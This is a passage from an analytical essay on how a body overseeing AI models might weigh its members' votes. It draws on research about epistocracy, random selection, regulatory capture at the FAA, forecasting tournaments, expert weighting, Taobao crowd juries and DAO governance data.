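Estlund's other objection, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), is that although education makes people better voters, other things being equal, educated people may also share biases that cancel out the benefit. Literacy tests once kept many poor black citizens in the American South from voting. A government could correct for race, class and gender by choosing a representative group of educated people, but it couldn't correct for biases that nobody had identified. Estlund thinks a reasonable person could reject the scheme for that reason, even without proof that such biases exist.

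Estlund's objection requires only that the suspicion be reasonable. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue that this suspicion also undermines the prediction that epistocracy would produce better decisions. They compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. Similarly, knowledge may improve each person's vote even if the people who acquire it are worse voters for other reasons, such as attitudes common in affluent circles. Testing this would require knowing which votes were correct, and people disagree about that in politics.

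This argument counts against giving extra votes for degrees, examinations or useful work, which are indirect signs of good judgment. It is much weaker against a score based on settled questions, which measures how often a person was right, whatever the reason. Such a score could still mislead if the settled questions differed from the ones the body had to decide. Members who were good at predicting whether testers would break a model's safeguards might be poor judges of how much risk the public should accept.

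Brennan admits that a ruling party or interest group could try to capture the agency that writes a competence test. He hopes public vigilance would limit the abuse. He also admits that nobody knows how well such tests would work, and suggests trying them on a small scale first.

### Choosing citizens by lot

A body can also treat people equally by giving each the same chance of a seat. American courts do this when they draw potential jurors at random from the adults in an area, though they then dismiss some for bias or certain kinds of incompetence. Kleros's jury draw favors people who lock up more tokens, so it doesn't treat people equally.

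Estlund notes that a random group, if it isn't too small, won't systematically favor any set of interests. If 30% of the public shares an interest, those people will form a majority on about 4% of randomly chosen panels of 12, but on only about one in 100,000 panels of 100. A company also can't buy a seat or know in advance whom to lobby.

Panel members also have more reason to study the question than voters in a large electorate, because each vote is more likely to decide the outcome. If everyone else is equally likely to vote either way, a member of a 101-person panel has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with about 0.08% for a voter in an electorate of a million.

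However, most people chosen at random will know little about AI safety at first. They would depend on whoever selected the expert witnesses and wrote the briefing papers, and a developer could try to influence those people instead. Random selection also needs a reliable list of real people, so it still requires identity checks.

### Did DAOs with equal votes last longer?

Rikken, Janssen and Roosenboom-Kwee (2023), in *Governance impacts of blockchain-based decentralized autonomous organizations*, compared voting systems across DAOs. They started with more than 6,000 projects that called themselves DAOs and kept 220 that carried out their decisions automatically, had more than ten transactions or proposals, and had at least two activity measurements. They counted a DAO as viable if it had two or more transactions or proposals in the 6 to 18 months between measurements, and 130 met that standard.

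| Type of DAO | Number | Still active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 42 | 31 | 74% |
| Votes weighted by tokens or shares | 125 | 70 | 56% |
| Votes weighted by reputation | 45 | 25 | 56% |
| No incentive scheme | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Some incentive scheme | 152 | 83 | 55% |

The table omits a few DAOs with mixed or unknown systems. The incentives included extra reputation for taking part and the hope that a token's price would rise. Rikken and colleagues say that groups without incentives were typically membership organizations, so the rows for equal votes and no incentives probably describe many of the same DAOs and shouldn't count as two independent findings.

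The difference between equal and weighted votes was statistically significant (*p* = 0.034) but small, and the evidence for incentives was weaker (*p* = 0.093). If one more DAO with equal votes had become inactive, a simple comparison of survival rates would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. When Rikken and colleagues counted activities instead of sorting DAOs into four activity levels, the effect of weighting disappeared (*p* = 0.996).

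Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that equal votes kept these groups active. Rikken and colleagues didn't record each DAO's purpose, and they suggest that many early ones may have grown out of altruistic communities. A group of friends with a shared fund might choose equal votes because they trust one another, and stay active for the same reason. A speculative project would be more likely to issue tokens and to collapse when prices fell.

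Viability also differs from competence and resistance to capture. A DAO that paid its whole treasury to an attacker in several transactions would count as active, while one that finished its work and closed would count as a failure. Laturnus (2023), in *The Economics of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, used financial measures for 2,377 DAOs and found that DAOs with higher voter turnout performed better. Ownership concentration had little to do with a DAO's valuation. Neither study measured whether members made good decisions.

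### What named judges can offer

Rikken and colleagues cite a definition of accountability that requires knowing who the participants are, so that someone can punish violations. Because DAO members are often anonymous or pseudonymous, the researchers had to measure how evenly each DAO distributed its voting power instead. An appointed body can be accountable under the cited definition because its members are known.

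A law can give members of an appointed body a duty to protect the public and require them to disclose their investments, sell shares in the companies they judge, and stay out of cases involving former employers. A token network can't enforce such rules if it doesn't know who owns the accounts. It may also require a financial interest, since nobody can vote without tokens.

Named judges can also see secret evidence. A review of a frontier model might include unreleased code or test results that show how to make a weapon. A government can vet five judges and prosecute them for leaks, but sharing the same evidence with thousands of anonymous voters would in effect publish it.

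Judges can explain their decisions in writing, leaving out dangerous details, so that a court or outside expert can look for mistakes. A vote count gives critics much less to examine. The government can remove a judge who takes a bribe or neglects the work, under rules set in advance. A network can take away a dishonest voter's tokens or reputation only if it can identify the offense, and the voter may return under another name.

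Estlund's objection to epistocracy doesn't necessarily rule out an appointed body. He says he may not want to reject the greater voting power of judges and appointed officials. Their authority can come from a public process that appoints them and can remove them, so they don't have to claim to be wiser than everyone else.

Someone still has to choose the experts on an appointed body well. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't bring back problems much like the ones that authority was meant to correct. If politicians can't tell good safety research from bad, they may appoint the wrong experts.

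### Appointees can be captured too

An appointed body has few members, so a company knows whom to influence. On a panel of five, it needs only three votes to get a product approved. It can offer members jobs after they leave, supply most of their information, or lobby the politicians who appoint them.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of a regulator depending too much on the company it oversaw. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its final report, published in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's behest. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of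 respondents who did FAA work said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing had also withheld important information from the FAA, so capture was only part of the problem.

Defenders of appointed bodies can reply that investigators of the failure had names, emails and signed approvals to examine. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve each employee who did this work and set penalties for supervisors who interfered with them. If anonymous token holders had approved the aircraft, Congress would have had much more trouble finding out who was responsible.

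But the investigation and the new law came after 346 people had died. Accountability after the fact is much less useful when one mistake could be catastrophic. It also requires an independent legislature, court or press able and willing to investigate. An appointed AI regulator would therefore need enough staff and access to test models itself. Otherwise it would depend on developers for evidence, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

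### Where the four positions part

Supporters of stake weighting, reputation weighting, payment for honest reports, and equal votes or appointed judges disagree mainly about five questions.

1. Who holds the weight? The case for unequal votes needs the extra weight to go to people who are better judges of the questions at hand.
2. Does the weight stay dispersed? Even a good scoring system becomes risky if a few people gain a majority, because their mistakes go uncorrected and an outsider has fewer people to win over. Mill's limit on extra votes addresses this, but a network would have to enforce it against people who secretly act together.
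3. Can someone buy it? Even where votes aren't for sale, a person with a high score, an appointed judge or a citizen chosen by lot can take a bribe. The positions differ over whose vote would cost most to buy and which purchases would be easiest to detect.
4. Are the voters disinterested? Supporters of stake weighting want voters to have money at risk, while supporters of appointed judges want to keep such people out. Peer prediction can fail if raters have a large outside interest in the answer.
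5. Does the task have ground truth? If it does, a body can find out whether weighting or payment improves accuracy. If it doesn't, no record can show who judges best, and the case for unequal votes has to rest on something other than accuracy.

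## Do heavier votes belong to better judges?

Fields such as forecasting allow the most direct test of whether people with more votes judge better, because the right answer later becomes known. The evidence is weaker for disputes that have no agreed answer. It is weakest for DAOs, where most studies measure token prices or growth instead of whether voters decided correctly.

### Forecasting tournaments

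The largest test came from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began in 2011. One entrant, the Good Judgment Project, used it to compare two ways of combining forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. In a prediction poll, people state a probability directly. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, forecast alone or forecast in a team, and collected their forecasts on 261 events. The experiment ran for two ten-month seasons, with up to 15 people in a team, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. After each season, the researchers moved the top 2% of forecasters, known as superforecasters, out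 of the experiment, so a few exceptional people can't explain the results.

The market beat a plain average of the polls in both seasons. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for typical over- or underconfidence. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20%.

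The researchers made all three changes together, so that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from weighting. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) separated the steps in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, using 535 people who traded in the tournament's third year. Each trader had to state a probability before placing an order, so the researchers could combine the same people's beliefs in several ways and compare the results with the market price. They scored both on 113 yes-or-no questions with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong). For each score, the last column of the table gives the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every question to earn it.

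| Method | Brier score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all forecasts | 0.283 | 62.4% |
| Average of the newest 20% | 0.249 | 64.7% |
| Newest 20%, with weights for past performance | 0.217 | 67.1% |
| The same, then moved toward 0% or 100% | 0.210 | 67.6% |
| Market price | 0.227 | 66.3% |

The weights reduced the score by 0.032, almost as much as dropping old forecasts did. The final step, which turns an average of 70% into 84% because averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious, reduced it by much less. These reductions would have been somewhat different if the researchers had applied the steps in another order. Past accuracy may also account for less than the full 0.032, because one description of the weights includes how often people updated their forecasts. The difference between the best poll method and the market was not statistically significant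 (*p* = 0.15).

The researchers gave each forecaster a score from 0.1 for the worst record to 1 for the best, then raised it to the fourth power to get that person's weight. The best forecaster therefore counted 10,000 times as much as the worst, and about 11 times as much as someone in the middle of the scale. They chose the fourth power using an earlier year's data, so they did not tune it to the test questions. But these forecasters, unlike some members of an oversight body, had nothing to gain from a particular answer.

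Atanasov reports that about 20 questions were enough for a useful record. *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018) also used data from the IARPA tournament and found that crowds of higher-ranked forecasters were substantially more accurate than those that included lower-ranked ones. Weighted crowds also did better than unweighted ones.

Good records were less helpful in *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which combined human and computer forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. Many forecasters skipped some questions, so the researchers filled in the gaps. For predictions of deaths, weighting people by past performance made the group's forecast worse with one method of filling the gaps and better with another. The two methods had the opposite effects for computer models. A voting network whose members often skip votes would have similar trouble comparing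 their records.

### Good records and large fortunes

Markets also give some people more influence than others, through money. People who bet more move the price more, and people who forecast well gain more money to bet. In Dana and colleagues' market, the ten most active traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. The market price scored better than an equal-weight average of recent forecasts (0.227 against 0.249, where lower is better) and slightly worse than a version weighted by past performance. This is some evidence that influence gained by successful trading goes along with skill, although a price also differs from an average in other ways.

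Even in that market, money was a rough guide to skill. Among people who had traded on at least 25 events, the correlation between the accuracy of their stated beliefs and their earnings was 0.55, so accuracy accounted for only about 30% of the variation in earnings. Luck and the size and timing of bets probably explain some of the rest. Atanasov found that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily, and that self-described experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than people who rated their expertise modestly.

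Those earnings came entirely from forecasting. A DAO's tokens are weaker evidence of skill because people can also get them by founding the project, buying early or making money elsewhere. Someone who got rich from property could buy 55% of the votes in a software network without having judged a piece of software. A good forecasting record requires correct forecasts, although a lucky person can build a short one. This matters because, in Tsoukalas and Falk's model, token weights make honest voters more accurate only if the larger holders are better informed.

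More recently, Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters, who are chosen for their track records, with Polymarket, where people bet real money, on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Superforecasters had an average daily Brier score of 0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket, and did better on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had an interest in the result. The 1,756 daily forecasts also covered far fewer meetings, so they provide much less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would.

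### Weighting experts with test questions

A panel that reviews AI models would probably have a dozen specialists rather than hundreds of forecasters. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, a method for weighting the experts on such panels. Organizations have used it to estimate risks from nuclear plants, volcanoes and contaminated food. Experts first answer test questions from their own field, whose answers the organizers know or will learn. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

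The method then checks how often the true values fall where the expert said they would. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the range, nine in its lower part, nine in its upper part and one above it. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored. If an expert's ranges miss four of the 20 values, two on each side, and the rest are split evenly between the lower and upper parts, the score is about 0.62. If they miss eight, four on each side, it drops to about 0.006. The method multiplies this score by another that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

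In early tests, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount that result. The tests used the same questions to set and evaluate the weights, and they measured success with the same formula that produced the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested performance weights on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions. In each study, they weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the questions and tested those weights on the rest, repeating this for different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. The advantage was largest when one expert was good enough to get all the weight.

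The test still measured success with Cooke's own formula, and the winning forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equal-weight ones, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to score 0.5. The winning forecasts won because their ranges were narrower. A body that needs to know how bad an accident could be might prefer the wider equal-weight ranges.

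Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the middle estimates were from the truth, which does not depend on the formula. When they took a plain average of the experts' middle estimates, the errors were typically 1.65 times as large as with performance weights. When they instead combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights and then took the middle, the errors were only about 13% larger. Even that may overstate the advantage of performance weights, because this comparison does not appear to have held back any questions for testing.

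Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled each panel's answers among its members. If the experts were equally good, shuffling would make little difference to how far apart their scores were or how well the best one did. Under that assumption, the probability of differences as large as those between the real and shuffled panels was between one in a million and one in a trillion. Cooke adds in Resources magazine that good forecasting doesn't correlate with citations or status. If so, a reputation score based on professional standing could give the most votes to the wrong experts.

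Real differences in skill can be hard to measure in individuals. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten test questions are too few to show whether an expert is well calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. This is compatible with Atanasov's figure of about 20 questions, because rough scores can improve a large crowd's average even if they misrank many of its members. A mistake about one person matters much more on a panel of five.

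Related test questions make the scores even less reliable. Suppose half the questions concern oil prices in a year when the market unexpectedly crashed. A good expert could miss all of them in the same direction because of that one surprise. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. It also estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the estimates depend on how one models the connections. Other critics object that the weights depend heavily on which questions the organizers choose.

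Weighting experts equally can also cause problems when they estimate quantities. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that some experts' estimates are so far off that a plain average may not stabilize as more experts join. If nine experts say a repair will cost about $1 million and a tenth says $1 billion, the average is about $101 million. A median would avoid this problem without requiring anyone to rate the experts.

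### Crowd juries on Taobao

In many disputes, no later event shows who was right. *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, by Kwan, Yang and Zhang, studies volunteer juries that settle disputes on Taobao, a large Chinese online marketplace, such as whether a seller owes a refund for goods that did not match their description. Between June 2016 and February 2018, about 155,500 jurors cast 6.2 million votes on more than 618,000 cases. Each vote counted equally, and the first side to reach 16 votes, or seven for part of the period, won. Jurors earned experience points for every case they judged, whether or not they agreed with the majority.

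Kwan and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare votes with, so they looked for favoritism. Taobao assigned cases nearly at random, which let the researchers compare buyers and sellers who had voted on the same case. Seller jurors were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to side with the seller. Sellers received about 40% of all votes, so this was a relative difference of about 10%. The bias was larger in close cases.

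Experience removed most of the bias. Among jurors with no experience points, the gap between sellers and buyers was 23 percentage points. At 133,547 experience points, which take more than 10,000 cases to earn, it was 1.3. Half of all votes came from a small group of very active jurors with at least that many points. The typical juror had only about 141, for which the same formula gives a gap of about 14 percentage points. Individual jurors also tended to become less biased as they judged more cases, so the improvement did not come only from biased jurors leaving.

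These results somewhat support weighting votes by experience, at least where members favor their own side. But the points measured how many cases a juror had judged, and a juror can be impartial and still misread the evidence. Weighting votes would also have corrected few biased outcomes on Taobao. In Kwan and colleagues' simulations, bias changed the outcome of no more than 2% of cases, because jurors' biases partly canceled out and many cases were not close.

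Assigning cases by experience worked better than enlarging the juries. Raising the winning total from 7 votes to 16 reduced the number of affected cases by only 4 to 17%, because larger juries included more beginners. In the simulation, sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to beginners reduced the number by at least 40%. A network could therefore use experience to choose who hears a difficult case and still give each juror one vote.

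Taobao showed returning jurors how their earlier cases had ended. Jurors who saw that the majority had ruled against their own side more often than they themselves had became more biased in later votes. An oversight body that published its vote counts could have the same problem if its members already saw themselves as representing industry or its critics.

### Token votes and the fortunes of DAOs

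Studies of DAOs cover many more organizations than studies of expert panels, but they provide much less evidence about voters' competence. The studies below examine what happened to the organization or which options won, and none tests whether large token holders vote for better proposals than small holders do.

Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, compared the concentration of voting power with growth in 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. They measured concentration by squaring each voter's share of the votes and adding the squares, so one voter with all the votes gives 1 and three equal voters give 0.33. On average, concentration was 0.32 and the three largest voters cast about two-thirds of the votes. They measured growth as the weekly change in the dollar value of assets deposited with each DAO's service.

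DAOs grew more slowly after weeks in which voting power was more concentrated. Han and colleagues report that weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower when concentration was one standard deviation higher. That figure leaves out the part of their formula that weakens the effect as concentration rises. The full formula gives a drop of about 2 points at the average level of concentration. Above a concentration of 0.67, further concentration went with faster growth. Their explanation is that someone with a middling share can swing a vote for private gain while others bear most of the loss, but someone who owns nearly everything would bear most of it themselves. If they are right, a large stake is most likely to make voters careful when they hold nearly all the votes.

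The researchers also looked at 138 DAOs that had given away tokens. Voting power became less concentrated after the giveaways, and the predicted fall in concentration was again associated with faster growth. This doesn't show that lower concentration caused the growth, because free tokens can attract users and deposits by themselves. Laturnus had found little connection between concentration and valuations.

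Deposits are a poor measure of how well a DAO makes decisions. A DAO can attract them by paying unsustainably high interest, and it can lose them by rightly closing a dangerous service. Han and colleagues acknowledge that deposits can also fall because a proposal puts the money to use, and they found a similar pattern when they counted users instead. But user growth doesn't show that voters decided correctly either, since an AI review body that approved every model might well gain users among developers.

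Appel and Grennan, in *Decentralized Governance and Digital Asset Prices*, used token prices instead. They studied 150 DAOs and about 11,000 proposals, and measured how much more or less a token's price changed than expected around the time a proposal was adopted. Prices did better in DAOs whose rules encourage participation, such as free voting, or improve security, such as requiring several people to approve a change. Prices did worse in DAOs whose rules make proposals harder to pass, such as supermajority requirements. Appel and Grennan do not claim that the rules caused the differences.

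A token's price reflects what traders expect its holders to gain, so a proposal that harms other people, such as users or the public, can still raise the price. The price also reacts mainly to surprises. If a proposal would raise a token's value by 10% and traders are already 95% sure it will pass, the price will rise by only about half a percent when it does, however good the proposal is.

Evidence from token prices is more favorable to concentrated ownership, at least in a crisis. Yang's 2025 University of Minnesota dissertation, *How Emerging Technologies Reshape Governance and Market Practices through Disintermediation*, examined 115 DAOs and 42 cyberattacks on them. Tokens with more concentrated ownership had better returns after an attack. A one-unit increase in the dissertation's measure of inequality was associated with returns more than 10% higher. Yang attributes part of the difference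 to turnout, since large holders have reason to vote when their money is in danger. Turnout was highest at moderate levels of concentration and lower at either extreme.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with slower growth in concentrated DAOs. A few large holders may be able to agree quickly on an emergency repair and still exploit smaller holders at other times. A price can also recover because large holders keep their tokens or buy more, which doesn't require good judgment about the repair. To show that large holders had judged well, Yang would have needed to assess the repairs, for example by checking whether they prevented a second attack.

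Votes can also be a poor guide to voters' judgment if people copy one another. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analyzed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot between 2020 and 2023. Snapshot normally shows who wrote a proposal, how each person has voted and which option is ahead. The option the proposer voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option the proposer had not chosen. The advantage was 27.1 points for options that expressed approval and 7.7 points for options at the top of the list.

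Some of the author's advantage came from their own tokens. Among proposals on which both the author and other people voted, removing the author's votes reduced the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7. The advantage was also smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points. Balietti and colleagues use "bias" to mean an association and do not claim that voters chose an option because of its author. Authors may know the subject better than most voters, and many revise their proposals in public until most members agree. But if voters do follow the author, thousands of votes may contain little more evidence than one, and the log-odds formula would overcount them.

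Researchers could test competence in DAOs more directly by using proposals that make measurable promises. If a team asks for $500,000 to deliver software by June, anyone can check in July whether it did. With a few hundred such proposals, researchers could compare how often large holders, small holders and members with good records backed the teams that delivered. They would learn less about rejected proposals, since nobody would know what those teams would have done with the money.

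## Does earned reputation stay spread out?

A network that gives heavier votes to good judges can still end up controlled by a few people. Even when nobody can buy reputation, members can build up large scores over the years, and those with the most votes may decide who gets more. The platform DAOstack provides the fullest record of how this works, because its members voted with non-transferable reputation from 2019 to 2023.

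### Reputation on DAOstack

*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) covers all 92 DAOs on the platform and draws on interviews with six active users. Each DAO kept its own reputation scores, and nobody checked them against a record of correct decisions. Members were supposed to earn reputation by taking part, completing tasks and voting in line with the community's values, but a DAO usually handed it out at the start or granted it later by vote. Members could submit a proposal asking for more, and one user said finding the votes was sometimes "a painful process".

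Half of the DAOs had three or fewer members, and only six had more than 100. Just 26 had any proposals and at least three voters. The table shows six of the larger DAOs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount of reputation, to 1, when one member has it all. The last column gives the smallest number of members who together held more than half of the reputation.

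| DAO | Members | Months with proposals | Gini coefficient | Members holding a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dxDAO | 489 | 46 | 0.90 | 16 |
| Genesis Alpha | 268 | 18 | 0.38 | 62 |
| necDAO | 140 | 20 | 0.89 | 5 |
| PrimeDAO | 95 | 10 | 0.47 | 18 |
| CuraDAO | 55 | 17 | 0.22 | 20 |
| dOrg | 31 | 16 | 0.71 | 3 |

dxDAO began as the governing body of a trading service and later funded other software projects. Just 3% of its members could outvote everyone else. In Genesis Alpha, through which users helped to run DAOstack itself, that took 23%.

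A good weighting system should produce some inequality. In the earlier group of one expert who is right 90% of the time and four voters who are right 60% of the time, the best weights have a Gini coefficient of 0.38, the same as Genesis Alpha's. dxDAO's figure is much harder to defend by differences in accuracy. Under the log-odds formula, if its top 16 members were each right 90% of the time, they could outvote the other 473 only if the others were right less than about 52% of the time. That is possible, but nobody has measured how accurate either group was.

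Larger DAOs tended to be more unequal. The correlation between a DAO's size and the percentage of members who made up a majority was −0.36. Davó and colleagues connect this to the "iron law of oligarchy", the idea that groups that start out democratic end up controlled by a few. Age may explain part of the pattern. Ten of the 26 active DAOs had a Gini coefficient below 0.2, and all ten had proposals in eight months or fewer. Of the eight with proposals in at least 12 months, six were above 0.6. Many small DAOs may have looked equal only because they closed before anyone had time to gain much reputation. Davó and colleagues give a single figure for each DAO, so it isn't clear whether dxDAO's reputation became concentrated over time or was concentrated from the start.

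Genesis Alpha's votes were evenly spread, but it still broke up in 2020 after its members and the DAOstack team disagreed about its aims, accountability and money management. dxDAO handled 2,356 proposals on two blockchains and was one of the last two DAOs active on the DAOstack platform.

### Who voted, and what members said about power

In the active DAOs, about 65% of members never voted, and the average proposal drew votes from 8% of members. In dxDAO the average was 0.8% of 575 members, or about five people. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) lists dxDAO's treasury at $81 million. With so few people voting, the Gini coefficient of all members' reputation is little help in working out who made the decisions.

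The six interviewed users agreed that reputation and voting depended mainly on access to tokens, even though nobody could buy reputation from another member. Three said people needed money to join some of the DAOs, such as Genesis Alpha and PrimeDAO. Each vote was also a blockchain transaction with a fee, and two of the six had stopped voting because of the expense. One called the whole thing "a rich men's game". Another said some people messaged members privately to get proposals passed.

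Four of the six interviewees considered such hierarchies natural and not necessarily a problem, while two considered the voting undemocratic. One of those two still thought reputation was a good way to reward merit, but said it hadn't worked that way on DAOstack. Six people are too few to show how common these experiences were, and they were interviewed in late 2021, when the platform was already in decline. But they did identify ways for wealth and lobbying to influence a system whose votes were not for sale.

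### Bets that fast-tracked proposals

Money also had an official role. By default, a DAOstack proposal needed support from holders of more than half of all reputation, no matter how many members voted. To avoid deadlock, the platform let anyone, including outsiders, bet GEN, a tradable token, on whether a proposal would pass. If the bets in favor exceeded the bets against by a large enough ratio, the proposal was "boosted" and needed only more votes for it than against it. The designers hoped profit-seeking outsiders would identify the proposals members wanted, so members wouldn't have to study every one.

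Among proposals that closed before June 2021, 97% of the boosted ones passed, compared with 48% of the rest. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because Davó and colleagues' figures imply that predicting approval every time would have been right for about 78% of all proposals.

Boosting also made approval easier. Suppose a DAO has 100 points of reputation, with 6 points cast for a proposal and 2 against. The proposal fails under the default rule but passes if boosted. Betting that a proposal will pass can therefore help it pass.

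Few independent forecasters took part. Members placed 83% of the bets, in support of their own DAOs' proposals, and nearly a third of proposals received a bet from the person who made them. These proposers could also vote for their proposals and ask their friends to do the same. Davó and colleagues conclude that betting became a way for wealthier members to speed up their own proposals.

Even independent bettors would have been predicting whether a proposal would pass, which is different from whether it was good. If five members vote to pay one of them for useless work and nobody else votes, the proposal passes and the people who bet on it win. Most boosted proposals passed with few votes and no opposition, which could mean that everyone agreed or that hardly anyone was paying attention.

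### How other voting systems compare

Sharma and colleagues compared ten DAOs with different voting systems and calculated two Gini coefficients for the people who voted in each. The first uses each voter's average voting weight, and the second multiplies that weight by the number of proposals the person voted on. Seven of the ten DAOs appear below.

| DAO | Source of votes | Voters | Gini, weight only | Gini, weight and turnout | Voters holding a majority |
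|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | Tokens | 2,483 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 15 |
| BitDAO | Tokens | 284 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 6 |
| Bankless | Tokens | 3,234 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 268 |
| Moloch | Shares | 15 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2 |
| dxDAO | Reputation | 278 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Proof of Humanity | One per person | 3,086 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1,448 |
| Meta Gamma Delta | One per person | 19 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 9 |

The dxDAO row deserves little trust because a Gini coefficient of 0.99 among 278 voters would mean that one account had almost all the power, whereas Davó and colleagues found that it took 16 members to form a majority. They counted all members, while Sharma and colleagues counted only those who had voted, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. dxDAO was also the only reputation-weighted DAO of the ten, so the comparison can't show that reputation generally concentrates power more than tokens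 do. The safer conclusion is that making votes non-transferable did not keep power widely spread in dxDAO.

Proof of Humanity, which keeps a register of verified people, had nearly equal voting weights. Its Gini coefficient still rose to 0.73 when turnout was included, because some people voted on many more proposals than others. Equal votes kept anyone from gaining a large permanent advantage but didn't make people take part. Meta Gamma Delta also had even weights, but its proposals received an average of only two votes.

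Power became more evenly spread over time in both of these DAOs, but less evenly spread in five that used tokens, including Compound, BitDAO and Bankless. For Proof of Humanity, Sharma and colleagues relied on entropy, which rises when votes are more even but also when more people vote, so some of the improvement may have come from more people voting. Other differences between the DAOs could also have affected the results, and Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding that one person, one vote is always better.

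Proof of Humanity also limits how much voting power members can gain by collecting other people's votes. A member who votes on behalf of *n* others gets 1 + √*n* votes, so a member with 16 supporters gets 5 votes instead of 17. Spreading support across several members produces more votes in total. If the same 16 people split equally among four members, each member gets 3 votes, for a total of 12. Like quadratic voting, the rule depends on identity checks.

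*Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024), a larger analysis of DAOs, likewise found that power was more evenly spread where more small holders took part. This is a correlation, and the causation could run either way, since people may be more willing to vote where their votes make a difference.

### Delegates and informal reputation

Many token-based DAOs have no reputation scores, but the votes that holders lend to delegates serve as an informal reputation. Delegates can lose these votes quickly, unlike reputation on DAOstack, because holders can take them back without anyone else's agreement.

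Holders seem to reward good work to some extent. Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, studied accounts that were among the five largest voters on at least one Uniswap vote between September 2020 and April 2022. Those that had made proposals received about 59 times as many borrowed votes as those that hadn't, and most of this advantage went to people whose proposals had succeeded. But accounts affiliated with Andreessen Horowitz, an early venture capital investor in Uniswap, received at least 2,689 times as many as those that weren't. Ratios that large probably reflect how few borrowed votes the typical account had. Even so, a link to a powerful investor mattered much more than a record of proposals. In the 11 binding votes the firm took part in, its affiliated delegates voted against it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the arrangement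 made Uniswap look more decentralized than it was.

Evidence from MakerDAO, which issues loans in its own digital currency, is more encouraging. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* (Fan, Shu and Xie, 2025) followed its delegates for two years from October 2021. It counted a vote as correct if it supported a proposal that significantly raised the price of MakerDAO's token or opposed one that significantly lowered it. Delegates who voted correctly more often gained more delegated votes over the following month. A one-standard-deviation improvement in voting record was associated with 1.5 percentage points more growth in delegated votes, compared with average growth of about 2%. Delegates who owned more of the token, or who had relevant experience, tended to vote correctly more often. Those whose other token holdings gave them interests that conflicted with MakerDAO's did worse.

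A token's price is a narrow measure of whether a vote was correct, but the study shows that some holders watched what their delegates did and responded.

Delegated votes may still end up with very few people. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) examined five large DAOs and found that the Gini coefficient of delegated voting power was above 0.94 in all of them. In the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain accounts readable names, one delegate held more than half of the delegated power. It took 16 delegates to reach a majority in Uniswap and 13 in Compound.

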